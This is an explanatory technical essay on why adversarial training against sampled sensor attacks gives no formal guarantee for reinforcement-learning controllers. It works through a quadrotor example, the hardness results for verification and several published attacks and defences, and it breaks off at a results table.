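# Why adversarial training on sampled attacks gives no formal guarantee in safety-critical reinforcement learning

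## Perturbed observations, adversarial training and formal guarantees

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns over many attempts to collect more reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to robot hands, quadrotors and self-driving cars. The controller is now usually a neural network, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output. A controller's input comes from sensors, which are noisy and which attackers can sometimes tamper with.

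Adversarial training is the usual remedy. During training, an attack algorithm searches for changes to the sensor readings that harm the controller, and the controller trains on the changes the algorithm finds. This can make the controller harder to attack, at least with the same algorithm. It proves nothing about harmful changes that the algorithm missed, which a formal guarantee must also cover.

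### A quadrotor that must hold its altitude

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) includes a test system simple enough to follow by hand, a quadrotor that can move only up and down. Its state s consists of its altitude z relative to the target height and its vertical speed v. The controller outputs an action a between −1 and 1, which sets the thrust. The vertical acceleration is (a + 1)/(2m) − g, with a mass m of 0.05 and gravity g of 9.81. At a = −1 the drone falls freely, at roughly a = −0.02 it hovers, and at a = 1 it accelerates upward at about 10.2 m/s². An episode lasts three seconds and starts with the drone at rest, anywhere from four metres below the target to four metres above it.

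The policy maps the agent's observations to its actions. Here it is a neural network with two hidden layers that takes z and v as input and outputs a. The reward after each step is −(|z| + 0.01|v|), so the best possible reward is zero and altitude error counts for far more than speed. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with each successive reward discounted by another factor of γ = 0.99.

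Wendl and colleagues build on a training method that uses two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training on recorded steps moves the critic's estimate at each step toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate at the next step. It then adjusts the actor's actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. After training, the drone can fly without the critic, but an attacker with a copy can still use it because it ranks actions from good to bad.

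The policy and the drone form a closed loop. Each action changes the altitude, which changes the next reading and therefore the next action. A wrong reading thus affects the altitudes, readings and actions that follow, which makes the problem harder than it is for an image classifier, which processes each input independently.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Suppose the drone hovers exactly at its target and the altimeter reads 0.1 metres too low. The policy commands a climb, and the drone climbs from its true height, not the measured one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The state-adversarial version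 adds, for every state s, a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may substitute for s. The adversary is a function ν that picks an observation ν(s) from B(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the next state and the reward depend on the true state s.

In most of the experiments, B(s) is a box, so every coordinate of ν(s) lies within ε, the perturbation radius, of the same coordinate of s. For the quadrotor with ε = 0.1, the altitude reading may be off by up to 0.1 metres and the speed reading by up to 0.1 metres per second, in either direction and in any combination. The adversary represents the worst that the noise could do within these bounds, and need not be a person.

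Two older models are similar, but neither covers worst-case errors in observations. A partially observable decision process has inaccurate observations, but it assigns them fixed probabilities, so it describes average noise and cannot represent the worst case. A robust decision process covers the worst case, but its adversary changes the system itself, for instance by making the drone heavier, and the policy still observes the true state.

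The designer's objective is now a maximum over a minimum:

max over π of min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the action at time t is π(ν(sₜ)).

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of the policy π, the lowest return that any allowed perturbation can cause. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case return.

Each half has its own difficulty. For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the strongest adversary is itself an ordinary decision problem, in which the "actions" are false observations and the rewards have their sign reversed. Its solution satisfies

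V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γV(s′)],

where the policy chooses its action from ŝ and the next state s′ follows from the true s. With a handful of states, a computer can solve this exactly by sweeping through them repeatedly. With continuous states and a neural network in the middle, it generally cannot. (One can still train an attacker by reinforcement learning to approximate the answer, which gives a learned adversary.)

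Even in tiny problems, there may be no single policy that achieves the outer maximum from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where the adversary may pass off any state as any other. The best ordinary policy earns a return of 100 from every state when there is no attack. Under attack it earns zero, because the adversary always shows it a state that leads it to choose the wrong action. A policy that ignores its observations and picks each action with equal probability earns 50 either way. Under attack, no deterministic policy does at least as well as this random one from every starting state, and no policy of any kind is best from all of them. Robust policies can also perform much worse than ordinary ones when there is no attack.

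### How adversarial training replaces the minimum with an attack

Adversarial training comes from image classification. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states the goal as choosing network weights that minimise the expected value of an inner maximum, which is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. (In control the signs are reversed, because the designer maximises return and the adversary minimises it.) By definition, if the inner maximum is small, no allowed perturbation can do much damage. But training needs a concrete number at every step, and computing the inner maximum for a large network takes a great deal of computation. Adversarial training instead uses an attack to find one perturbed input, and trains the network on that input as though it were the worst one.

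*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applies this to actor-critic training, starting from a policy that already works. At each time step, the attack computes a false state from the true state s. The actor chooses its action from the false state, the simulator applies that action to the true state, and the usual weight update follows. The policy therefore trains on one sampled attack per step, out of the infinitely many perturbations in the box.

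The simplest of the common attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. It takes a single step:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s)).

Here J is a measure of harm and ∇J(s) is its gradient with respect to the observation, which shows how J responds to a small change in each coordinate. The attack uses only the sign of each entry and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied it to game-playing policies that choose among a few actions. The paper assumed that the policy's highest-ranked action was correct and used J to measure how far the output moves away from it.

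A hand-written quadrotor policy, a = −0.02 − 0.5z − 0.3v, illustrates the step. The attacker wants the drone to climb, so J is the commanded action. The gradient is (−0.5, −0.3), and both components are negative, so the attack lowers both readings by 0.1. This raises the action by 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, which in this model means an unwanted upward acceleration of 0.8 m/s². Because the policy is linear, no other point in the box raises the action further. A neural network is not linear across the whole box, so the single step can miss the worst point.

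Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It starts at the true observation or at a random point in the box, computes the gradient there, and moves each coordinate slightly in the harmful direction. If a coordinate leaves the box, the projection moves it back to the edge. The attack then repeats from the new point, typically ten times or more. For continuous control, the natural measure of harm is the critic's estimate Q(s, π(ŝ)), which the attacker wants to lower. It uses both states because the policy chooses the action from the false state ŝ, but the action takes effect in the true state s. Zhang and colleagues point out that Pattanaik's version computed the gradient with the false state in both places, and they found the corrected form more successful.

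The strength of PGD with a critic depends on the quality of the critic, so Zhang and colleagues also proposed an attack that needs no critic, the maximal action difference attack (MAD). It searches the box for the observation ŝ that makes the policy's action differ most from its action on the true state s. For a deterministic policy, this means maximising the squared distance between π(ŝ) and π(s). The gradient of this squared distance is zero at ŝ = s, so an attack that started there and followed the gradient would never move. MAD therefore adds random noise to the gradient at each step, then moves and clips as PGD does. On the quadrotor, it finds the reading that distorts the thrust most, regardless of whether more or less thrust would do greater harm at that moment.

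Zhang and colleagues tested different attacks on the same policy, within the same box (ε = 0.075), and found large differences in return. The policy had ordinary training and controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its average return was about 3,168 without perturbation, 2,915 under random noise and 1,505 under MAD. An attack that first trains its own critic reduced the return to 779, and combining that attack with MAD reduced it to 734. The worst-case return is therefore at most about 734, but these experiments do not establish how much lower it is.

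Huang and colleagues published the first attacks on trained policies in February 2017, on four Atari games. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more, even though a change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. In May 2017, Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, retrained a Pong-playing agent on FGSM perturbations and found it more resistant to FGSM, but warned that other attacks might still succeed. Pattanaik and colleagues circulated their training loop that December and presented it at a conference in 2018, though they tested the resulting policies mainly on altered physics, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole, and not on perturbed observations. Several rounds of attack and defence had passed without a formal model by the time Zhang and colleagues introduced theirs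 in 2020.

### What counts as a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proof that a statement holds for every allowed perturbation, for example that the policy commands less than half thrust for every ŝ in B(s). An attack can refute such a statement by finding one counterexample, but failed attacks don't prove it, however many are run.

Any attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return, because the worst perturbation is at least as bad as the one the attack found. A proof gives a lower bound, which Wendl and colleagues call verified performance. They compute it using enclosures, which are sets guaranteed to contain every state the drone can reach. Enclosures usually contain some unreachable states too, so the proven bound can be well below the true worst case. Neither a failed proof nor a failed attack settles whether the worst-case return is acceptable.

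Guarantees also differ in how much time they cover. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise from multi-step verification and illustrates both with a robot that steers by lidar. A step-wise guarantee covers a single decision, such as the policy never choosing "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead and the lidar has bounded noise. A multi-step, or closed-loop, guarantee covers the whole trajectory, such as the robot never hitting anything from any allowed starting point. Step-wise verification requires only the network, and Marzari and colleagues describe its tools as the most mature. Multi-step verification also requires a model of how the robot moves, and the amount of computation grows steeply with the length of the trajectory.

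Step-wise guarantees do not add up to a closed-loop guarantee, as the quadrotor example shows. A second linear policy, a = −0.02 − 0.5z − 0.05v, reacts less to speed than the earlier one. With ε = 0.1, an adversary can change any single action of the first policy by at most 0.08 and of the second by at most 0.055, so the second is more robust step by step. But if the drone starts at rest on its target and the policy updates continuously, an adversary with the full three seconds can force an altitude error of about 0.18 metres on the first policy and about 0.32 metres on the second. The second policy damps the drone's motion only weakly, so the adversary can build up an oscillation by reversing the sensor error in time with it.

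A guarantee about a policy's actions gives only a weak guarantee about its return. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss of return under the strongest adversary is at most a constant times the largest change a perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward. The returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if perturbations shift the probabilities by less than about one percentage point in every state.

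When an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, a proof can sometimes cover a whole episode. If the proof shows that no perturbation changes the chosen action at any step, the episode and its return stay the same. Zhang and colleagues proved this for every frame of their Pong test episodes, but only for the starting conditions they ran. If some steps lack such a proof, guaranteeing a return requires following every action the adversary might cause at each of them. Three possible actions at each of twenty such steps already give about 3.5 billion trajectories.

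## Theory: what a sampled attack can and cannot establish

For any policy and perturbation radius, three numbers come in a fixed order:

verified lower bound ≤ true worst-case return ≤ return under any attack found.

It takes an attack to lower the upper bound on a policy's worst-case return and a proof to raise the lower bound. If a new attack on the Hopper policy left it a return of 900, the upper bound would stay at the 734 from the earlier attack, and the lower bound would not change.

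*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a method that tightens both bounds for image classifiers. It starts from a misclassified image that an attack has found, and a verifier then checks whether any misclassified image lies closer to the original. Finding one lowers the upper bound on the smallest harmful change, while proving that there is none raises the lower bound. Repeating this narrows the gap between the bounds to any chosen precision, though at the time verifiers could handle only networks with a few hundred nodes.

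### A fault that gradient attacks miss

Let the drone hover at its target, and let x be the error in the altimeter reading, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 metres. Suppose the policy's climb command depends on x as follows:

f(x) = −x + 50·ReLU(x − 0.095).

ReLU(y) equals y when y is positive and zero otherwise, and most of the networks discussed here consist of such units. Outputs above 0.12 are unsafe. For most errors the policy behaves sensibly: it climbs when the reading is too low and descends when the reading is too high. In the last half centimetre the second term switches on, and the command shoots up from −0.095 to 0.15. (The attacker here wants a high output, not a low return, so the bounds trade places. An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum and a proof gives an upper bound.)

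The fast gradient sign method starts at x = 0, where the slope is −1, so it steps to x = −0.1 and returns an output of 0.10, which is under the limit. Projected gradient descent from the same start reaches the same point in smaller steps. The true maximum is 0.15, at x = 0.1. Any valid enclosure of the outputs over the whole interval must contain 0.15.

Random restarts help a little. The attack climbs to x = 0.1 only if it starts above 0.095, and that stretch makes up 2.5% of the interval. A uniformly random start therefore misses the maximum 97.5% of the time, and ten independent restarts all miss it about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). A 95% chance of finding it requires 119 restarts.

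With one input, 119 restarts take almost no compute, but the number needed grows quickly with more inputs. If a fault appears only when every input is in the top 2.5% of its range, one random start in 1,600 lands in that region with two inputs, and about one in four billion with six.

Attacks miss faults in trained networks too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) expressed image classifiers as optimisation problems and solved them exactly. On handwritten-digit classifiers, this method found an adversarial example for every test image where projected gradient descent had found one, and for some where the attack had failed. For two of the networks, it produced either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness for every test image, so the lower and upper bounds on error under attack were equal.

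### Training on the point that the attack found

Adversarial training would now train on x = −0.1. We can write the policy as −w·x + v·ReLU(x − b), starting with w = 1, v = 50 and b = 0.095, and training can adjust all three numbers.

If the training loss penalises only unsafe outputs, nothing happens, because 0.10 is a safe output. If training pushes the output down anyway, it can only do so through w. The ReLU is off at x = −0.1, so the output there is 0.1·w, whatever v and b are. Halving w lowers the output at the attacked point from 0.10 to 0.05, and the policy looks twice as robust. But the output at x = 0.1 rises from 0.15 to 0.20, because the −w·x term had been cancelling part of the spike. (A constant term could lower the whole curve, but training also has to keep the command near zero when the reading is accurate.)

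Training on x = 0.1 would have fixed the policy. The gradient there is mainly in the b direction, and raising b by 0.005 removes the spike from the interval.

The mathematical case for adversarial training rests on Danskin's theorem, from 1967. For suitably smooth functions, it lets a designer use the gradient of the loss at the worst input as the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues relied on the theorem but conceded that its assumptions do not hold for their networks, because ReLU units are not smooth and the attack finds only approximate maximisers. They argued from their experiments that the gradients are useful anyway. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack which stops well short of the maximum can mislead the update. This happens in the example, where training lowers w even though raising it would reduce the worst-case output.

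*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts a 2023 result that even an update computed at an exact maximiser can raise the worst-case loss, because there may be several maximisers and the right update direction depends on all of them. For example, if we change the 50 in the example above to 40, both ends of the interval give an output of 0.10, so an attack that returns x = −0.1 has found a maximum. Lowering w to 0.9 then reduces the output at the left end to 0.09 but raises the output at the right end to 0.11.

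*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that adversarial training converges if the attack gets close enough to the maximum at each step. The paper measures closeness using the gradient at the point the attack finds. This criterion can detect an attack that stopped too early, but not one that converged to the wrong point. In the example, it gives a perfect score at x = −0.1. The theorem's assumptions have to exclude functions like the one in the example, and running the attack is not enough to confirm that they hold for a given network.

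Adversarial training can still be useful despite these limits. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls it a heuristic to which Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but says it seems to give good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. The evidence for this is experimental, so its strength depends on how good the attacks in those experiments were.

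### Why no fast attack finds every fault

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and for any given pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input. A gradient attack can find the worst case within a single linear piece, but the number of pieces makes it hard to find the worst case across all of them.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses Katz and colleagues' result to show that the attacker's task, maximising the loss over a box of perturbations,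 is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time attack misses the maximum on some networks.

Approximate answers are hard to guarantee too. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied the smallest change that alters a network's decision, measured as the sum of the changes to all inputs. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of about ln n of this minimum, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

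Policies often have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, which helps. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of linear pieces grows at most in proportion to n^(h·d). For two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this figure is about 17 million with two inputs, few enough for a computer to go through one by one, but about 10⁶¹ with 17 inputs. Froese and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption about how hard logic problems are, no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case than listing the pieces.

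These theorems concern the hardest networks, and the network flying a particular drone may be much easier to analyze. They apply to both exact verifiers and attacks. Weng and colleagues note that an exact method could take a few hours to check a single input of a network with 300 hidden neurons. Their own inexact method ran more than 10,000 times faster than exact methods on small networks, but the radius it certified was two to three times smaller than the exact one.

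When there is no time to compute the exact worst case, a fast verifier still gives a valid bound on it, though a loose one. The result of a fast attack may equal the worst case or be far from it, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

### States that training never visits

Even a perfect attack covers only the states where someone runs it. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed how much this can matter, using a network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The training covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

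The experimenters first multiplied every pixel of each test image by a factor α a little below 1 and added a small constant β. This lowers the contrast and can turn the background slightly grey, but the digit is still easy to read. They then ran a standard gradient-based attack starting from the altered image. They also applied a stricter test, in which the allowed change shrinks along with the contrast.

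| α | β | Accuracy without attack | Attack success, change up to 0.3 | Attack success, change up to 0.3·α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. The mildest change, in the second row, did much less damage under the stricter test, but by the last row the protection was gone on both measures. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the attack's success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 62.6%.

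Zhang and colleagues explain this by distance from the training data. Adversarial training protects the neighbourhoods of training images, and attacks on ordinary test images also succeeded more often when the image was far from all training images, measured by the network's internal features. However, the altered images were hardly any farther away than the originals, so this distance could not be used to detect them.

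"The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack" acknowledges that its attack is outside the threat model of adversarial training, which considers only small changes to images like those in the training set. The paper also reports blind spots in networks trained with formal certificates, which had covered only the training images. Certified training therefore does not remove this gap by itself. Someone also has to run the verifier on the states that the deployed policy will meet.

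In reinforcement learning, the training states are mostly those the policy visits, so an attacker who pushes the drone off its usual path also pushes it toward states where training included few or no attacks. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem without perturbing any observations. They trained simulated humanoids to stand, then replayed every starting position that had led to a fall during training. One of the five agents they tested had learned to survive all of these positions but still fell from others.

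### Attackers outside the assumed set

Everything so far takes the set of allowed perturbations as given. If the altimeter can be off by 0.15 metres, training and proofs for ε = 0.1 don't cover the errors above 0.1. They also don't cover a late reading unless the resulting error stays within the box. Formal verification has this limit as much as adversarial training does, because a proof over B(s) holds only within B(s).

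Another weakness of adversarial training is that it depends on the attacker's goal. In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost below a limit κ. For example, a car may earn reward for speed and incur cost for leaving the road. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, point out that an attack designed to lower the reward may make the car slow down, which is safe.

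Another proposed attack makes the reward as high as possible instead of lowering it. The optimal safe policy has the highest reward among all policies that respect the limit, so if false readings make it earn more, it must be breaking the limit. The attack is also hard to notice, because the policy appears to be doing better by the usual measure. A policy trained only against reward-lowering attacks may never have encountered one like this, even though every false reading lies inside the box.

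### Errors that build up over a trajectory

An attack that chooses the worst false reading at each moment can miss the worst sequence of readings. For example, against the weakly damped quadrotor policy from the previous section, again with ε = 0.1, an attacker who pushes in the same direction for the full three seconds causes a peak altitude error of about 0.19 metres. Reversing the push once, after about 1.4 seconds, produces the error of about 0.32 metres reported in that section.

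Both attacks change every action by the largest amount that the box allows. The maximal action difference attack maximizes only the size of this change, so both score equally under its objective. An attack that uses a critic could score the second higher, but only if the critic has learned how the oscillation develops.

Even a policy without a neural network can have this weakness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a small grid with one target and several traps. The agent's policy is a lookup table that is optimal when the observations are accurate. The adversary may only report a cell next to the true one. By choosing these false positions in the right order, it keeps the agent away from the target and repeatedly sends it into a trap.

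Bounds derived from single steps loosen quickly for the same reason. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a policy that respects the limit κ without attack, the total cost under attack is at most

κ + 2LεC · (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) · (p + γ/(1−γ)).

C is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, so a perturbation can shift them by at most Lε. With γ = 0.99 and Lε = 0.01, a shift of one percentage point, a companion result shows that perturbing a single step adds at most about 2C to the expected cost. If every step is perturbed, the formula allows an increase of up to about 990C, but no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100C. The bound is therefore uninformative unless Lε is below about a quarter of a percentage point. The true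 harm may be far smaller, but establishing that requires analyzing the policy and environment together as a closed loop.

### What random sampling can show

Random testing can give a statistical guarantee. If each independent draw has probability p of producing a failure, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 1,000 draws without a failure, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%.

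In the one-dimensional example, the unsafe readings (those above about 0.0994) make up 0.31% of the interval. A test of 100 random readings misses them all about 74% of the time, and a test of 1,000 still misses them about 5% of the time. More importantly, an attacker who knows about the spike will choose x = 0.1 every time instead of drawing at random, so the rarity of unsafe readings gives no protection.

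The rule also requires independent draws from the conditions that matter, and the points a gradient attack returns are not independent draws from those conditions. Ten restarts that all end at x = −0.1 show where that attack ends up, but they give very little information about the rest of the interval.

Even when failures are purely random, testing for them can take a very large number of episodes. The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training. Of 50 agents saved during training, 36 never failed during random evaluation, so the test could not rank those 36. Uesato and colleagues also consider a car company that can tolerate at most one accident in 100 million miles. By the rule above, the company would need about 300 million miles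 without an accident to show that it meets this limit.

Searching for failures finds them much faster than random testing. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and used it to choose starting positions. In the median case, this search found a fall after 33 episodes, while random testing needed 110,000. This is a strong argument for testing with attacks, but the method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. The researchers acknowledge that the method is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

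Samples can also yield a worst-case proof if there is a limit on how much the output can change between them. Suppose a proof shows that the output changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any input (a Lipschitz constant of 10), and every sampled output is at least 0.1 below the unsafe level. Then all points within 0.01 of a sample in every coordinate are also safe. With ε = 0.1, the box is 0.2 wide, so covering it takes 10 points per dimension. That is an easy 100 points per state for two readings, but 10¹⁷ for 17 readings, which would take about three years per state at a billion evaluations per second.

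The Lipschitz constant itself has to come from a proof, because an estimate from samples can be badly wrong. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is −1 at each of ten evenly spaced points from −0.09 to 0.09. Anyone who therefore took the constant to be 1 would conclude that the output never exceeds 0.10, but the actual constant is 49. Froese and colleagues show that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that approximating it is NP-hard with two or more.

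### When one attack would be enough

Reinforcement learning provides a theoretical argument for adversarial training. Suppose the attacker is optimal, meaning that no other allowed attacker can do more harm. If the policy stays within its cost limit against this attacker, it stays within the limit against the whole infinite set of allowed attackers. Liu and colleagues make this argument for the attacker that maximises cost, and the logic is sound.

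Such an attacker also exists, and a computer can in principle find it by solving the attacker's decision problem for a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the update for the attacker's values is a contraction, meaning that each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps remove 99% of any initial error. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for evaluating both the reward and the cost of a policy under a fixed attacker, and they offer it as the theoretical justification for adversarial training. When a computer can carry out the sweeps, the result of the computation is both an attack and a proof.

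In practice, the attacker used in training is not the optimal one that the theory assumes. The sweeps require a value for every state and an exact search over B(s) at each state. With continuous readings and a neural network policy, Liu and colleagues instead train a critic to estimate future cost and follow its gradient to a false reading. The critic can be wrong, and the gradient can lead to the wrong end of the box, as in the one-dimensional example. In their formulation of the attack for a fixed policy, the critic also estimates future cost as if all later readings were accurate, so the attack looks for the best single false reading rather than the best sequence of them.

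Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper avoids this last problem by training the attacker with reinforcement learning over whole episodes, which produced much stronger attacks than earlier methods. But the attacker is now a neural network with no guarantee of reaching the optimum, so the paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks. An optimal attacker is also optimal for only one policy. Every training update changes the policy, so the argument applies only if someone finds the optimal attacker again for the final version.

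The premise failed in Liu and colleagues' own experiments. By their theorem, no allowed attacker can cause a higher expected cost than the cost-maximising one. Yet on a simulated four-legged robot with no adversarial training, their cost-maximising attack produced an average cost of about 66 per episode, while their reward-maximising attack produced about 121 within the same perturbation radius. The theorem concerns discounted costs and the experiment counted undiscounted totals, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Their cost-maximising attack probably caused far less cost than the worst allowed attack would have.

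## What happens when adversarially trained agents are attacked again

A policy can perform well under one attack and fail under a stronger one within the same perturbation radius. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) attacked policies for the Atari game BankHeist by changing each pixel by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary policy scored about 1,308 points without attack and zero under projected gradient descent. A policy with a defence called SA-Reg fell only from 1,245 to 1,176 under this attack, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning cut its score to 489 under the same pixel limit.

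SA-Reg dates from 2020 and the stronger attacker from 2021, so the first tests of SA-Reg could not have included that attacker. Researchers have since attacked existing defences again in two ways. Some tune a very large number of attackers against each finished policy. Others alternate between attacker and defender, training a new attacker after every defence.

### Learned adversaries

Gradient attacks such as projected gradient descent perturb one observation at a time. Learned adversaries instead use a neural network trained beforehand on the policy's behavior over many episodes. Three attacks that use learned adversaries are now standard.

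Zhang and colleagues introduced the oldest attack, Robust SARSA, in 2020. The attacker runs the policy, records the rewards, and trains its own critic to estimate the return from each state and action under that policy. A penalty keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, which makes the critic's gradient more reliable. The attacker then searches the box for the reading that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated return. This attack reduced the return of the Hopper policy described in the first section from about 3,168 to 779.

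SA-RL, the attacker from the previous section that trains by reinforcement learning over whole episodes, followed in 2021. It needs no gradients from the policy, which it can treat as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with ε = 0.15. An ordinary policy's return was 7,117 without attack, 1,836 under the maximal action difference attack, 489 under Robust SARSA and −660 under SA-RL. The last return is negative because SA-RL made the robot run backwards.

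SA-RL has to choose a value for every observed quantity, which means 111 numbers per step for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and thousands for an Atari screen. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made the problem smaller by splitting it. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning chooses the direction in which to push the policy's action, and an "actor" (unrelated to the one in actor-critic training) uses a gradient attack to find a reading that pushes it that way. The director's output is only as large as the policy's own action, at most 18 numbers for Atari games.

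With the first hand-written quadrotor policy, false readings can produce any command from −0.10 to 0.06 when the drone hovers at its target and ε = 0.1. The director picks a command in this range, and the actor finds altitude and speed readings that produce it.

Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker that solved PA-AD's objective exactly would force the lowest possible return. As with SA-RL, training is not guaranteed to find that solution.

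### Four defences

SA-Reg adds a penalty to ordinary training. For each state in the training batch, the penalty is the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at any reading in the box. A program can estimate this maximum with sampled attacks, which may give too low a value, or compute an upper bound without them, which may give too high a value.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) identifies an error in the original code for the attack option. Like the maximal action difference attack, the search needs random noise to start, and early in training the code added far too little. Several later defences built on this code and inherited the error. The paper also compares a ten-step version of the attack with the computed bounds and finds a very large gap. Some gap is normal because the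 bounds are loose, but a different, single-step attack found larger differences, so the ten-step attack was also missing a good part of the maximum.

SA-ATLA is the most direct form of adversarial training. It alternates between updating the policy and updating an SA-RL attacker, each against the latest version of the other. PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker. Both need extra episodes for the attacker, which roughly doubles the number of simulated steps. When Andam and colleagues timed training on HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA took nearly four times as long as training with no defence.

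Liang and colleagues designed WocaR-RL to avoid this cost. It trains a second critic that assumes an attack at every future step. For a recorded step with reward r and next state s′, the critic's target is

y = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′),

where A(s′) is the set of actions that some reading in B(s′) could make the policy take. For the hovering drone, A(s′) is the range from −0.10 to 0.06. The policy then trains to score well with both critics, and a weighted version of the SA-Reg penalty keeps the sets A(s′) small.

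Liang and colleagues proved that repeating this update gives the exact worst-case value of a fixed policy. Replacing A(s′) with an enclosure, which may contain some actions that no reading can cause, gives a lower bound. This is close to verified performance, but the implementation loses the guarantee because its critic is a neural network fitted to recorded steps and, for continuous actions, it searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps. Either approximation can produce an estimate above the true worst case. Andam and colleagues also report that the published code computed A(s′) for a radius of 0.01 on every robot, while the attacks on HalfCheetah used 0.15.

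### 2,328 attackers for each agent

Andam and colleagues compared these four defences with two others on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. RADIAL trains on computed bounds for the policy's outputs instead of on attacks. Advis, their own method, also starts from such bounds. It finds the worst action probabilities the bounds allow, then reweights recorded episodes to estimate the return those probabilities would have produced.

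All policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and trained for two million steps. Andam and colleagues then trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers against each agent. For each kind of attacker, they went through a fixed grid of settings such as the learning rate. By their count, earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers. Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes, and evaluating the six defences took about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot.

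The table gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest return that any attacker caused.

| Defence | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
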